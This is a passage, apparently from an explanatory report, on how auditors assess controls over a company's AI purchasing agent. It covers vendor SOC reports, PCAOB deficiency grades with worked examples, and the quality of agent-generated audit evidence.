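The laboratory company probably rents its agent from a software vendor, and the company's auditor can't easily inspect the vendor's systems. Vendors usually offer a report from their own auditor instead. In the US, a *SOC 1* report covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting, while a *SOC 2* report covers matters such as security and confidentiality. A vendor may offer a SOC 2 report when the customer's auditor needs a SOC 1.

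Each comes in two types. A Type 1 report describes the controls and their design at one date. A Type 2 report also covers tests of whether they worked over a period. Under the PCAOB standard, a report without such tests gives no evidence of operating effectiveness.

Even a good Type 2 report can leave gaps. Suppose it covers the year to 30 September, the laboratory company's year ends on 31 December, and the vendor changes the model in November. The report doesn't cover the new model. The laboratory company's auditor has to ask what has changed since September and may need further tests. The report may also exclude the separate company that developed the model, or assume that customers do certain things themselves, such as restricting who can raise the agent's limit. If the laboratory company doesn't do them, it can't rely on that part of the report.

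The quality of these reports also varies. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes concern about engagements that use identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Such a report is unlikely to cover the risks of a particular purchasing agent. According to Bacudo, the AICPA has also published guidance on how a vendor's use of AI affects both kinds of report. The company can ask whether the vendor's auditor followed it.

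No vendor's report shows that the agent read the laboratory company's invoices correctly. Under the PCAOB standard, the auditor can instead test the company's own checks on the vendor's work. If staff independently redo a sample of matches every month, their results may be better evidence than the vendor's report, and the company decides when the checks happen.

### How auditors grade a failure

The PCAOB standard defines three grades of control deficiency. A *deficiency* exists when a control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect errors in time. A *significant deficiency* is serious enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting. A *material weakness* creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or detect an error large enough to matter to investors.

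The grade depends on what could have gone wrong, regardless of what did. Suppose the laboratory company's auditor considers an error of £2 million material, and the company buys £4 million of goods a year through small orders that the agent places alone.

| Failure | Likely grade |
|---|---|
| One of 60 sampled approvals came five minutes late | Possibly none, if it was an isolated case |
| The weekly limit was off for three weeks, during which the agent ordered £230,000 of goods | Deficiency, or a significant one if other settings have the same weakness |
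| Nobody tested a new matching agent, which cleared £10 million of invoices in the last four months with no other check | Possibly a material weakness |

In the third case, the agent may have matched every invoice correctly, but the company still can't show that it had a working control. Under the standard, an auditor can't infer that a control worked from the absence of errors.

Another control can reduce the severity if it is precise enough to catch a material error. COSO describes an AI system that missed a monthly expense after a supplier switched to quarterly bills. Staff found the omission when they compared the month's costs with what they expected. A similar comparison at the laboratory company might catch £2 million of false invoices but would probably miss £13,000.

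If a company has even one material weakness, management cannot report that its controls are effective, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on them. The company can avoid this by fixing the weakness before the year ends, if the new control runs long enough for the auditor to test it.

This system leaves more room for autonomy over small purchases than companies might expect, because auditors don't have to test controls whose failure couldn't reasonably lead to a material error. If an agent could spend only £200,000 a year, the auditor might not test its purchases. A bank's supervisor or a public body's auditor may still care about them, since neither has to use the same materiality threshold.

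### Whether agents leave better evidence than people

Agents can leave more evidence than human buyers do. A buyer who phones three suppliers may write down only the winning price, while an agent can save every quote without extra effort. People's records are often poor even when their purchases are sound, as GAO found with US government purchase cards. COSO also expects AI to make practical some documentation and checking that would otherwise be too much work.

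Complete electronic records also allow an auditor to test every transaction instead of a sample. A program can compare all the laboratory company's 20,000 orders with the limits in force when each was placed, and list any that broke them. The PCAOB standard recognises complete testing when software can do it effectively. For limits, testing every order removes the doubt that comes with testing only 60.

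The main objection, found in the same standard, is that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, a million log entries from a system that the agent can edit may be weaker evidence than one signed delivery note.

More records can make an audit harder. CalCPA reports that a PCAOB board member warned that inspectors might tell audit firms to "turn over every rock" in the documentation of their AI models, which could make AI more expensive to defend than manual sampling. The warning was about auditors' tools, but a company that saves everything its agent writes could have the same problem.

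A well-designed system with an agent should leave better evidence than people do of what happened, in what order and within which limits. But it is no better at showing why the agent chose a supplier, whether the laboratory needed the goods or whether the manager read the order before approving it.

The laboratory company can test its evidence before the auditor arrives. According to CalCPA, an auditor's own papers must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the work and its conclusions. The company could apply the same standard by taking 20 payments from its bank statement and asking an internal auditor who has never worked with the agent to reconstruct each one. If the internal auditor has to ask the agent's developers what a record means, the company should fix the record while the developers still remember.
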